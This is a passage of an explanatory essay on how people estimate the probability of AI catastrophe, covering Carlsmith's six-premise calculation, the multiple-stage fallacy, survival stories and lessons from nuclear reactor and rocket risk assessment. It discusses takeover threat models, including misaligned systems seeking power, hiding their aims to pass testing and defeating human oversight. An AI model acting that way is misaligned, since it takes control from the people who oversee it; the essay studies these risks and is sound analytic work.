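Alexander is right about the counting, and the 480 outlines show the same mistake in the opposite direction. The number of ways to survive or die doesn't by itself change the risk. Nor does the fact that every specific scenario is unlikely place a useful limit on their total probability, since even good futures are unlikely when described in enough detail.

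But Cowen's remark about destruction contains a better argument than any of the three. If disasters are easy to describe, people will produce long lists of them whether or not AI is dangerous. Evidence that is equally likely either way shouldn't change anyone's estimate of the risk. So a person who became more worried because there were so many scenarios should return to their earlier estimate, which may itself be high. The argument doesn't show that the risk is low, and it doesn't apply to worries based on other grounds, such as how developers train AI systems.

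One can also read Cowen as rejecting numbers altogether. Economists have long separated risk, where the odds are known as they are at roulette, from a deeper uncertainty, often named after the economist Frank Knight, where nobody has a sound basis for calculating them. On this view a figure like Alexander's own 33% for human extinction is false precision. Alexander's advice for total ignorance has a weakness here. Asked whether "bloxors" are "greeblic", two words that mean nothing, Alexander would answer 50%. Now apply that to the starship. It might destroy us, trade with us or ignore us, and these exclude one another. If each gets 50% because we know nothing, the total is 150%, which is impossible. Ignorance gives different answers depending on how one divides up the possibilities, which is the very fault that Alexander found in Cowen. (The 33% doesn't come from this rule. Alexander attributes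 it to long thought about the question.)

Someone who distrusts single numbers can still use ranges. If each of the ten pathways has a probability between 0.1% and 5%, and nobody knows how they overlap, then by the union rule the total could be anywhere from 0.1% to 50%. Someone with only that range has no basis for announcing 33% or for calling the danger distant, because "distant" is a claim about the top of the range. Cowen's argument goes wrong here because he describes the risk of extinction as remote, while radical agnosticism would leave it unknown.

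Cowen isn't consistently agnostic about benefits, either. He predicts that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad, and that AI could help extend American power. If nobody can forecast the effects of a radical new technology, we should reject these predictions too.

"It'll be fine" is still an unfair summary of the essay. Cowen expected large disruptions, supported research on alignment and had paid for some of it. The recommendation to "take the plunge" rests mainly on the claim that the old stability is ending with or without AI, so preserving it is not an option. The starship comparison doesn't address this claim, because nobody on Earth is deciding whether to build the starship or expects to gain by building it before a rival does. Cowen's claim is about what to do, and it could be correct even if the risk were high. In May 2023 Cowen was still asking people worried about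 AI for a more convincing case, according to the episode description in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023).

### Losing to a chess champion

A person can sometimes foresee how something will end without foreseeing how it will get there. This argument is older than Cowen's view that no one can foresee these futures, and it challenges that view. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and most pessimistic writers on AI risk, explains it in *Belief in Intelligence*. A weak chess player can't predict Garry Kasparov's moves, but can predict that the game will end in one of the very many positions where Kasparov has won. Likewise, a visitor whose friend is driving to the airport through a strange city can't predict any of the turns but still expects to get there.

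In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares use the chess engine Stockfish in place of Kasparov. They add that the more intelligent a system is, the harder it is to predict its actions and the easier it is to predict that it will achieve its goal. In a review of the book, Adler says they separate "hard calls" about the path from "easy calls" about the endpoint. For example, an ice cube in a cup of water will melt, although nobody can track its molecules.

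This is correct as a point about probability. A chess game between a beginner and Kasparov can go in an astronomical number of ways, and almost any complete sequence of moves has a negligible chance of occurring. But the probabilities of all the sequences in which the beginner loses add up to nearly 100%. So the fact that every scenario is improbable does not show that the general claim is improbable.

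According to Yudkowsky, the spectator's confidence comes from knowing what Kasparov wants and that he is strong enough to get it. The airport example depends on the same two things. The friend's turns are as unpredictable as Kasparov's moves, but the trip ends well for the passenger because the friend wants the passenger to catch the flight. If a superintelligent system shared people's aims, the same reasoning would predict a good outcome by an unforeseeable route. To predict a bad outcome, one has to show both that the system has a winning advantage and that its aims conflict with ours. Barnett (2024), in *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, complains that people keep mistaking analogies for arguments, and anyone who uses the chess analogy without establishing these two premises makes that mistake.

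In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal played the chess engine Stockfish with some of its pieces removed, to test how much intelligence can make up for a shortage of resources. Titotal is an amateur with a rating of roughly 1100, compared with about 2200 for a master and an estimated 3549 for Stockfish 14. The usual rating formula gives the amateur about a one in 1.3 million chance in an even game. With Stockfish's queen removed, titotal won nine games out of ten, mostly by exchanging pieces at every opportunity until the extra queen decided the game. With two bishops removed, the results were about even. With only a rook removed, titotal lost about 20 games in a row before drawing one, and took about 30 more to win one.

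Titotal concludes that a cleverer opponent doesn't automatically win. People who caught a rogue AI system early might have the world's armies on their side while the system still depended on humans for electricity and servers.

Newer chess results weaken that lesson. Programmers have adapted the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero to play with pieces missing. In November 2025 it played 38 slow games against strong club players and masters, starting 31 of them without one of its rooks. It won 18 of those 31 games, drew 8 and lost 5, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). Its opponents in those games had an average rating of 2166, about a thousand points above titotal's, and every human who won played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by Stockfish.

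In fast games the engine can give up even more. In early 2026 it played without its queen against opponents who gave up only a knight, with about three minutes a side. International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games against it at the slower of the permitted speeds, and only Jeffery Xiong, one of the strongest blitz players in the world, finished ahead, by 20 to 14, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). The project estimates that at that speed, even a player with a full set of pieces needs to be close to international master strength to break even against the engine without its queen.

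With a rook missing, the engine played about 600 rating points worse against people who had 90 minutes than against people who had three minutes. So the handicap that makes a game fair depends on how long the weaker side has to think and how well the stronger side has prepared for that kind of game. Titotal's basic point still holds, since there is always some handicap too great to overcome. But the handicap that looked large enough with one engine was far too small with another, and nobody knows how large it would need to be in a conflict between people and an AI system.

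Real conflicts also differ from chess, in some ways that favour AI and others that favour people. Titotal notes that secrets, new technology and betrayal would help the more intelligent party. People also might not notice a conflict until they had lost their advantage, whereas chess players know they are in a game. On the other hand, a chess engine has complete information about the board and the rules, which an AI in a real conflict would lack. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* argues that wars and elections may be too complex for anyone to predict or control fully, however clever they are. If so, a superintelligent system would have some of the same difficulty predicting the future that Cowen thinks people have.

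The rules of chess make one player's win the other's loss, but no rule guarantees that an AI's aims conflict with people's. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) starts the usual argument a step earlier, with the premise that a superhuman AI system is likely to be "goal-directed" at all, and looks for gaps in that premise as well as in the later steps. A system that answers questions without trying to bring about any particular future has no goal that could conflict with anyone's.

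Yudkowsky and Soares do argue that an AI system's aims would be opposed to ours. According to a review in Lawfare, they compare training to evolution, which favoured people who survived and had children but produced people who crave ice cream and Doritos. Training an AI system to be helpful could similarly leave it with strange goals for which humans are of little use. This is a reason to expect some mismatch between its goals and ours, but it doesn't by itself show that the mismatch would be large enough to kill everyone.

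A blog post called *AI risks* (2023) makes the opposite case by dividing dangerous things into two groups. Fire, smallpox and hippos are dangerous on their own, while knives and grand pianos are dangerous only when people use them badly. The post puts AI in the second group because computers had become far more capable without ever resisting being switched off. This observation describes the systems of early 2023, so it can't settle how later ones behave.

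Some critics accept the chess argument once its premises are in place. In The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the reviewer agrees that humanity would lose to a superintelligent system with long-term goals and no particular wish for people to flourish, but wanted a much fuller defence of the book's other assumptions. The conjunction rule shows how much depends on them:

P(AI takeover) = P(a system gets the advantage) × P(its aims are opposed to ours, given the advantage) × P(people lose, given both)

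With invented values of 50%, 20% and 95%, the result is 9.5%. It would rise only to 10% if the last step, the one that chess illustrates, were certain. If the chance of opposed aims were 2% instead of 20%, the result would be just under 1%.

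## Published calculations of the risk of AI catastrophe

Several people have calculated the risk using probabilities they were prepared to defend, instead of invented ones like those in the takeover formula. Their results run from far below 1% to more than 90%. Much of this spread comes from disagreement about AI, but some comes from how each author sets up the calculation. Suppose four things about AI are uncertain, and a forecaster with no strong views gives each a 50% chance of going well. If a catastrophe happens only when all four go badly, its probability is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. If humanity survives only when all four go well, the probability of survival is 6.25% and the probability of catastrophe is 93.75%.

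### Carlsmith's six premises

Much of the later debate goes back to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI risk. Carlsmith considered a single pathway, in which AI systems seek power that nobody meant them to have and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. They also make plans and understand how gaining power would help those plans succeed.

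The argument has six premises. Carlsmith gave each one a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the six.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
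| Some of them seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two premises at 40%, the third and the fifth, lower the total most. On the third, Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to expose many faulty systems before release, and thought a system would need fairly specific motives to hide its aims and pass. But competition might push companies to release systems they didn't trust. On the fifth, he noted that $1 trillion of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the end of human power. People might get the problem under control after a disaster of that size.

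Carlsmith didn't consider the 5% estimate reliable. The total ranged from about 1% with low figures throughout to about 40% with high ones, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also had doubts on more general grounds, because specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

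In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%, without giving new figures for the premises. Modest increases in the original figures would be enough to produce this change. For example, raising the 65% figures to 75%, the 80% figure to 92% and the 40% figures to 46% would double the overall estimate to 10.4%.

Reviewers who assigned their own probabilities to the premises disagreed far more widely. The philosopher David Thorstad's overall estimate was 0.00002%, and that of Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, was 65%. They gave similar probabilities, 75% and 77%, that such systems would be possible by 2070. But Thorstad gave the third premise 0.1% and the fifth 0.5%, while Kokotajlo gave them 75% and 95%. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to about 44%, well below his overall estimate. He objected, among other things, to multiplying so many steps.

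### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky named this problem the "multiple-stage fallacy". A forecaster breaks an event into stages, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies until the event looks very unlikely. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes three causes in Yudkowsky's account. People avoid extreme probabilities, so adding stages lowers the result whatever the subject. Someone who never goes above 80% gets at most about 51% from three stages, 26% from six and 11% from ten. People also treat a stage as necessary when the event could happen without it. And when they estimate the probability of a later stage, they fail to imagine how different the world must be if all the earlier stages have already happened.

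An invented example shows how much conditioning matters. Suppose a forecaster thinks the world is equally likely to be careful or careless about AI. In the careful world, each of four safeguards has a 10% chance of failing. In the careless world, each has a 90% chance. Overall, the first safeguard has a 50% chance of failing. But if it fails, the world is probably the careless one, so the chance that the second also fails rises to 82%. After two failures the third has an 89% chance of failing, and after three the fourth has a 90% chance. The probability that all four fail is therefore 33%, whereas a forecaster who enters 50% at every step gets 6.25%.

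The conjunction rule is sound and both forecasters multiply correctly, but the second uses the wrong figures. Carlsmith discussed the fallacy in the report and added that some events do depend on many conditions, which a forecaster can overlook by combining them into one or two premises. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He didn't think this ruled out bias, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

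Carlsmith also accepted that some of his premises aren't necessary for a catastrophe. Someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, for example, without a strong incentive. For that reason he called the 5% a lower bound and suggested adding a percentage point or two. In a discussion of the draft, he doubted that such cases made up more than half of the risk. Even if they made up half, the total would only double to about 10%, so unnecessary premises can't explain the gap between his estimate and one of 90%.

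Harms was answering a more recent calculation by a philosophy blogger known as Bentham's Bulldog, who had reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Bentham's Bulldog listed five ways in which humanity might escape catastrophe from misaligned AI:

- Nobody ever builds AI systems that could seize power (10%).
- Ordinary training makes such systems safe (70%).
- Better alignment methods work where ordinary training doesn't (70%).
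- People catch dangerous systems in time, shut them down and ban them (60%).
- AI turns out to be unable to defeat humanity (20%).

The chances that each escape fails are 90%, 30%, 30%, 40% and 80%, which multiply to 2.6%. (The blogger called even this figure "totally fucking insane" as a risk for humanity to run.)

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy and denied committing it, arguing that each figure already assumed that the earlier escapes had failed. Harms replies that claiming to make this assumption does not ensure that the figures reflect it. The review recommended an "outside view" of each step, roughly a general figure for situations of that kind. But by the fourth step, a forecaster should be imagining a particular world in which every attempt at alignment has failed. Harms shows that relying on general figures can also produce alarming results. Someone who thinks 99% is a reasonable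 chance of surviving AI in a year like 2093, and applies the same figure to every other year, ends up with a 63% chance of catastrophe within a century.

The effect of leaving out a route to catastrophe is easier to measure. Bentham's Bulldog separately estimated an 8% chance of catastrophe from people misusing AI, three times the result of the multiplication. The second and third escapes don't rule out misuse, because they produce AI systems that do what their makers want, and the makers could want something terrible.

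### Bates's estimate of 1.6%

Bates, a health economist, obtained an even lower figure from a survey of members of three online communities. The 42 respondents gave probabilities for steps like Carlsmith's, assuming that somebody does build AI with broadly human-level abilities. Using one central figure for each step, Bates calculated an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. Bates then wrote a simulation that picked one respondent's answer at random for each step and multiplied the answers. Over 5,000 runs, the typical result was 1.6%.

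A few very low answers cause most of the drop. An answer of 10% at one step cuts the running product to a tenth of its value, and later answers can't raise it again, because even 100% leaves it unchanged. About half of the simulated results were below 3%, while about one in twenty was 50% or higher.

The other cause is the kind of average Bates used, the geometric mean of the odds, which a single tiny value can pull down a long way. Suppose we are equally likely to live in a world where the risk is 0.1% or one where it is 30%. The probability of catastrophe is then 15%, the ordinary average of the two, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 2%. The geometric mean can be a sensible way to combine several people's forecasts of one event, but Bates describes the simulated results as worlds we might be living in, and the chance of catastrophe is then the ordinary average across those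 worlds. Bates acknowledges that the ordinary average stayed at perhaps 15%. So the survey supports the claim that we probably live in a low-risk world, but it doesn't support using 1.6% as the chance of disaster.

Bates also warned that the simulation fails if answers to different steps are correlated, and they probably are. A person who expects alignment to be hard often also expects a misaligned system to win. Carlsmith's reviewers gave positively correlated answers for 13 of the 15 pairs of premises, although a dozen reviewers are too few to establish much. The simulation combines a pessimist's answer to one step with an optimist's answer to the next, which produces sets of beliefs that hardly anyone holds.

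### Soares and the things that must go right

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5% but thought that number "much too low". He regrouped Carlsmith's six premises into three and gave them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. In 2022 he instead treated disaster as the default, with survival requiring many things to go right. He put the chance of ruin from misalignment alone at more than 90% within our lifetimes.

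Soares himself raised the objection that his argument looks like the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. He admitted that the items on his list are correlated, because a civilisation that can solve one of these problems is more likely to solve the others. Some can also substitute for each other, since a good enough technical solution would reduce the need for worldwide cooperation. The chance of survival is therefore higher than the product of the separate chances.

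In the example of the careful and careless worlds, the probability that all four safeguards work is 33%, the same as the probability that all four fail. If humanity needs all four to work, allowing for the common cause lowers the risk of catastrophe from 94% to 67%. If catastrophe needs all four to fail, it raises the risk from 6% to 33%. The two results are now much closer, but they still differ because they are based on different claims about how many working safeguards are enough.

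Soares kept his high figure because he expects the common cause, humanity's general competence, to prove poor. His evidence included the American government's handling of Covid-19 and the tiny share of AI research that goes into alignment. He accepted that listing more problems could not lower the chance of survival below the chance that he is wrong about competence. The 90% figure therefore depends mostly on a judgement about institutions, and the length of the list gives a reader who trusts them more no reason to accept it.

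Eli Lifland, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, makes a related complaint in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Carlsmith framed the task as avoiding a catastrophe, while Lifland would frame it as reaching a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. A world that gets through 2070 without a catastrophe may face the same danger in 2071. Lifland suspects that Carlsmith's framing biases people towards low estimates.

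The same estimate can give a different impression depending on whether it is stated as the chance of disaster or the chance of avoiding it. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070, and found this "an awful lot of confidence". Carlsmith gave the estimate in both forms in an appendix. In the positive version, there is a 35% chance that the systems won't be possible, failing that a 65% chance that safe ones won't be much harder to build, and failing that an 80% chance that humanity won't lose power. The chance that at least one of these holds is about 95%. Rewording an argument doesn't change the answer if the probabilities are consistent, but it does if people assign moderate probabilities to whichever version they are reading.

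### Four survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, also begin with survival, but they disagree with Soares about how much it takes. A *survival story* is an account of how humanity avoids catastrophe although AI keeps developing or is stopped. The three philosophers describe four, and any one of them is enough:

1. Technical plateau: scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. Recent progress counts against this, and so does the possibility that AI systems will help to improve AI. Millions of systems with merely human abilities might also be dangerous.
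2. Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research. The whole world would have to agree to stop, although each country and company could gain by continuing.
3. Alignment: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity. Competition for resources could bring those goals into conflict with ours, as could people's attempts to control it.
4. Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any system that aims to destroy humanity. This would have to work almost perfectly for thousands of years, because small risks add up.

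Cappelen and colleagues compare the stories to slices of Swiss cheese, a common picture in accident prevention. Each slice has holes, and an accident happens only if something passes through all of them. The probability of destruction is therefore a product of four failures:

P(destruction) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban, given no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails, given neither plateau) × P(oversight fails, given that the other three have failed)

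They then calculate the result for five imaginary people. The middle columns show the chance that each story succeeds if the earlier ones have failed.

| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
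| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Small disagreements grow quickly in this calculation. The pessimist thinks each story nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does, which makes destruction 6,561 times as likely. Measured by the chance of survival, though, they differ by a factor of only about three, at 34% and 99.99%. A sixth person, who gives every story between 5% and 25%, gets a risk between 32% and 81%. (The published lower figure is 24%, which is what five stories would give instead of four.)

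Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". They argue that someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance still needs 75% confidence in alignment or oversight to keep the risk below 5%. They think the difficulties with each story make such optimism hard to justify. But someone who spreads their confidence evenly needs only about 53% in each of the four stories to get a risk below 5%, and at 60% each the risk is 2.6%. These estimates are consistent with the calculation, so an objection to them has to rest on the case against each story.

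Their figures also describe a different risk from Carlsmith's. They cover a few thousand years, while his stop at 2070. They include extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives. They exclude a world where AI rules politically but leaves people a good deal of personal freedom, which Carlsmith could count as a catastrophe.

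### When one safeguard depends on another

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, accepts the product formula but questions the 50% that the moderate optimist gives to oversight. The best way to watch over very powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is itself aligned. Grossi therefore divides the ways in which oversight could succeed into two equally likely kinds, those that need aligned AI and those that don't. By the time the calculation reaches oversight, alignment has already failed, so the first kind is no longer available. The chance that oversight succeeds falls from 50% to 25%, and the risk becomes:

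0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 9.375%

A ban on powerful AI would also be a crude form of oversight, but the calculation already assumes that there is no ban. Of the three kinds of oversight (those that need aligned AI, a ban or neither), only the last remains possible. If the three were equally likely before these assumptions, the chance of oversight falls to a third of 50%, or about 17%, and the risk rises to 10.4%. Grossi describes the first increase, from 6.25% to 9.375%, as roughly a third, but it is a half.

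This is the conditioning problem again, although the calculation came with a warning that each figure must assume the earlier failures. A moderate optimist who followed that instruction would have excluded the unavailable methods before settling on 50%, so the figure would need no correction. Grossi's exact figures also depend on how the methods are divided up. For example, if only one of ten equally likely kinds of oversight needed aligned AI, the risk would be 6.9%. Grossi notes that giving equal chances to the chosen categories is controversial. We can be more confident of the correction's direction than its size, because the direction only requires that some methods of oversight depend on aligned AI or a ban.

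Safeguards can affect one another in ways that are harder to put into the formula. In one of Grossi's examples, an accident frightens governments into cutting off money for AI research, but the ban fails and a powerful system appears anyway. By then the methods for controlling it are out of date, so the attempted ban has made oversight less likely to work. Cappelen and colleagues describe the reverse effect. A safety device stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030, so nobody is alarmed enough to ban further research, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. Without the device, the loss of the city might have led to a ban.

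### Dung's two bounds

Leonard Dung, of Ruhr University Bochum, proposes using both kinds of calculation together. Adding up the probabilities of the ways AI could destroy humanity tends to underestimate the risk, because an author will probably miss some of them. Multiplying the chances that each survival story fails tends to overestimate the risk, because an author will probably miss some survival stories. Dung therefore treats the first figure as a lower bound and the second as an upper bound. If the lower bound is higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates must be wrong.

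Dung's example of a neglected survival story is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them misaligned. None can take over because the others would stop it, much as no single person has been able to destroy humanity. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne classify this kind of stalemate as an extreme case of oversight. Dung replies that the label makes no difference to the estimate. If nobody considered a stalemate when choosing the figure for oversight, that figure is too low and the estimated risk is too high.

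Under the proposal, Carlsmith's original 5% and the moderate optimist's 6.25% would put the risk in a narrow range. With Carlsmith's revised figure of more than 10%, the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, which means there is a mistake somewhere, according to Dung's rule. But the probabilities aren't necessarily wrong, because the two calculations define catastrophe differently. The bounds are comparable only if they concern the same outcome over the same period.

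Even then, they protect only against leaving stories out. Suppose the correct figure for the risk is 10%. A pessimist might give one destruction story a 30% chance and each of the four survival stories 10%, and so place the risk between 30% and 66%. An optimist might give the destruction story 0.005% and each survival story 90%, and so place the risk between 0.005% and 0.01%. Both ranges miss the correct figure, yet neither pair of bounds crosses. The crossing test detects only contradictions between a person's two estimates, and someone who is too pessimistic or too optimistic about AI is likely to be so in both.

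The upper bound also holds only if every survival story really ends in survival, a weakness that the five escapes of Bentham's Bulldog illustrate. An author who counts "the AI does what its makers want" as an escape, without considering what the makers might want, will set the upper bound too low.

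## Pathways missing from the list

Dung's two bounds are useful because authors overlook both ways to die and ways to survive. Engineers who assess nuclear reactors and spacecraft have had a similar problem since the 1950s, and they can compare their lists of possible accidents with the accidents that later happened.

### Reactor accidents before and after Three Mile Island

In 1953 a statistician at General Electric, which ran the Hanford reactors that made plutonium for American weapons, proposed calculating the chance of a disaster by examining each event in the chain leading to it and combining the results. The company soon found that it couldn't produce realistic figures, partly because its staff had difficulty imagining all the paths to failure, according to *WASH-1400*, a history of the subject (Bartel, 2016). In the 1960s a contractor put the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident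 between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 quadrillion a year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. The government didn't believe these estimates. The contractor had trouble accounting for single causes of several failures, such as a maintenance mistake that disables two pumps at once.

The first full attempt was the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, usually known by its document number, WASH-1400. More than 50 people worked on it for three years. They used two kinds of diagram. An *event tree* starts with a problem, such as a broken pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A *fault tree* starts with a system failure and works backwards to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it. The study concluded that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (a reactor-year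 is one reactor running for one year).

Seven experts under the physicist Hal Lewis then reviewed the study for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, approved of the method but thought the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. They couldn't tell whether its probabilities were too high or too low. They called a mathematically complete list of accidents "conceptually impossible". In practice, they wrote, analysts need to be able to show with reasonable assurance that they have left out only small contributions to the risk.

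The reviewers had some evidence on that point, because reactors had by then run for several hundred reactor-years. If the study had missed an important kind of accident, its early stages might have started to appear as near misses that matched nothing on the list. The reviewers knew of no such near miss, except possibly a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. Some concluded that unlisted accidents might multiply the risk by a small factor, but not by ten. Others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up".

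Six months later, on March 28, 1979, a pump failed at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and the backup pumps didn't work because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and stuck open, but the control panel showed it as closed. Cooling water escaped, operators misread their instruments and turned off pumps they needed, and part of the core melted.

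WASH-1400 had partly foreseen this. Earlier safety work had concentrated on large breaks in the cooling system, but the study showed that small leaks mattered more than people had thought. It listed the pathway from a small leak to a melted core, but not the scenario in which operators misread a meter and turned off the pumps. The reactor of this type that it analysed also had a different design.

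Robert Budnitz, one of the Lewis reviewers, said 40 years after the study that it had missed no important accident sequences. That is a fair description of the pathways, but some of the trouble at Three Mile Island came from misjudging known dangers. According to GAO's *Three Mile Island*, in which Congress's auditors reviewed the investigations of the accident, the regulator had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but hadn't considered most of them important. A list of AI catastrophes could likewise include the right entry but give it far too low a probability.

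### How much risk the lists left out

Missing scenarios can make the total too low even when every pathway is on the list. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) estimates the shortfall by comparing the actual risk early in a programme with the risk that engineers could have calculated from causes they understood at the time.

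| System | Actual early risk compared with the risk from understood causes |
|---|---|
| Delta rocket | About the same |
| Atlas rocket | About 3 times |
| Space Shuttle, before its 25th flight | About 5 times |
| Nuclear reactors | 4 to 10 times |
| Molniya and Soyuz rockets | About 10 times |

*Challenger* broke up on the Shuttle's 25th flight after hot gas leaked past a rubber seal in a booster. Delta did well because its designers had replaced the parts that failed in an earlier rocket, Thor, which had lost five of its ten first-year launches. Soviet engineers developed Molniya and Soyuz under extreme time pressure.

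The figure for reactors is less certain because it rests on three accidents (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima), and only the first involved an American reactor, the kind WASH-1400 assessed. A later American study, with 15 more years of data, found that the plants were safer than WASH-1400 had estimated. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* had also argued that the 1975 figures were probably too pessimistic, and that if they were too optimistic, it was by a factor of less than four.

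Benjamin and colleagues suggest that when designers of a new system use new technology under significant time pressure, and cost or schedule matters to them at least as much as safety, they should assume that unknown and underrated causes add about four times the risk of the understood ones, making the total five times the calculated figure. AI companies racing each other to release new models seem to fit that description, but the multiplier can't simply be applied to estimates of AI risk. It would raise Carlsmith's original 5% to 25%, but it would raise an estimate of 30% to an impossible 150%. The rule comes from small probabilities built up from the failure rates of parts, whereas a personal estimate of AI risk may already include an allowance for the unknown.

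The rockets' total risk fell by half about every 40 flights, because engineers found the cause of each failure and removed it. People could learn from smaller AI accidents in the same way, but not from an existential catastrophe.

### What engineers do about it

One response is to put the unknown into the diagram. Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, add a branch called "unknown failure causes" to the fault tree. If known and unknown causes are independent, the union rule gives the new branch's probability:

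P(unknown causes) = (P(total) − P(known causes)) / (1 − P(known causes))

If the known causes give a rocket a 10% chance of failing, and experience with similar rockets suggests a total of 30%, the unknown branch has a probability of 0.2 / 0.9, or about 22%. The total has to come from outside the diagram. Rockets have never done much better than one failure in 200 launches, so a calculated failure rate of 1 in 5,000 for a new rocket is probably missing something.

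There is no such record for AI. A person whose listed pathways add up to 5%, and who feels that the overall risk is 10%, could give the unknown branch about 5.3%. But that figure comes only from the gap between the list and the feeling, so someone with a different feeling would get a different number.

Another response is to make a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the risk from a known omission. Guidance from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes how to do this for hazards that an operator's analysis doesn't cover, such as a type of flood. If the estimated risk is still tolerable, the operator can leave the hazard out of the detailed model. This works only for omissions that someone has noticed.

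Engineers also add safety margins and several layers of protection, which can help against causes nobody has thought of. At Three Mile Island, the containment building limited the release of radiation even though nobody had predicted the operators' mistake. A smoke alarm would likewise still work if a fire started from a cause missing from the list.

An accident analysis can also leave out the ways people might prevent a disaster. The Browns Ferry fire burned for seven hours and affected more than 1,600 electrical cables, 628 of them important to safety. Operators could no longer monitor the plant normally, so they made emergency repairs to the systems needed to shut the reactor down, and there was no meltdown. WASH-1400 had no good way to quantify this kind of improvisation. Lewis and colleagues considered this omission a major reason the study's probabilities might be too high.

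### The catch-all

Philosophers call the entry "anything not listed" the *catch-all*. The probabilities of rival possibilities have to add up to 100%, so if the list may be incomplete, some of the 100% belongs to the catch-all. In 1970 the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony argued that there was no sensible way to decide how much.

Suppose the owner of the house smells burning plastic. The smell is quite likely if the wiring is at fault and unlikely if the chimney is, so the owner should suspect the wiring more than before. But how likely the smell is under a cause that isn't on the list depends on what that cause is, so the owner can't raise or lower the probability of the catch-all in any definite way.

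Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn proposed in 2016 that the catch-all should have no numerical probability. Every conclusion is then conditional, as in "if the truth is on this list, the wiring is probably at fault". When somebody thinks of a new possibility, they move it from the catch-all to the list and recalculate the other probabilities. This avoids making up a number for the unknown, but an owner can't use it to work out the total risk of fire.

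The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued that the missing entries are often the ones that matter. Scientists commonly support a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if they have thought of the serious ones. Stanford's study of the history of science suggests that, for fundamental theories, they often haven't. Physicists in 1850 had excellent evidence for Newton's account of gravity, but none of them had conceived of general relativity, which fits the same evidence. Forecasting a disaster is easier in one respect, because it doesn't require a fully correct theory. WASH-1400 identified a small leak as a possible cause of a core melt, although it did not predict the misread meter.

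Grossi applies the catch-all to the four survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues. They had suggested adding an entry for "other survival stories", and Grossi shows how much depends on its value. The moderate optimist's risk was 6.25%. If the catch-all is a fifth story that also has a 50% chance of success, the risk falls by half, to 3.1%. If it turns out to contain four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.39%:

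0.0625 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0039

These results differ only in how many unknown things the optimist supposes there are. Grossi concludes that nobody can give the risk a definite number, or even a range, without assuming something about the catch-all. The unknown stories might also affect the known ones, for example if an event that blocked one of them also made oversight harder.

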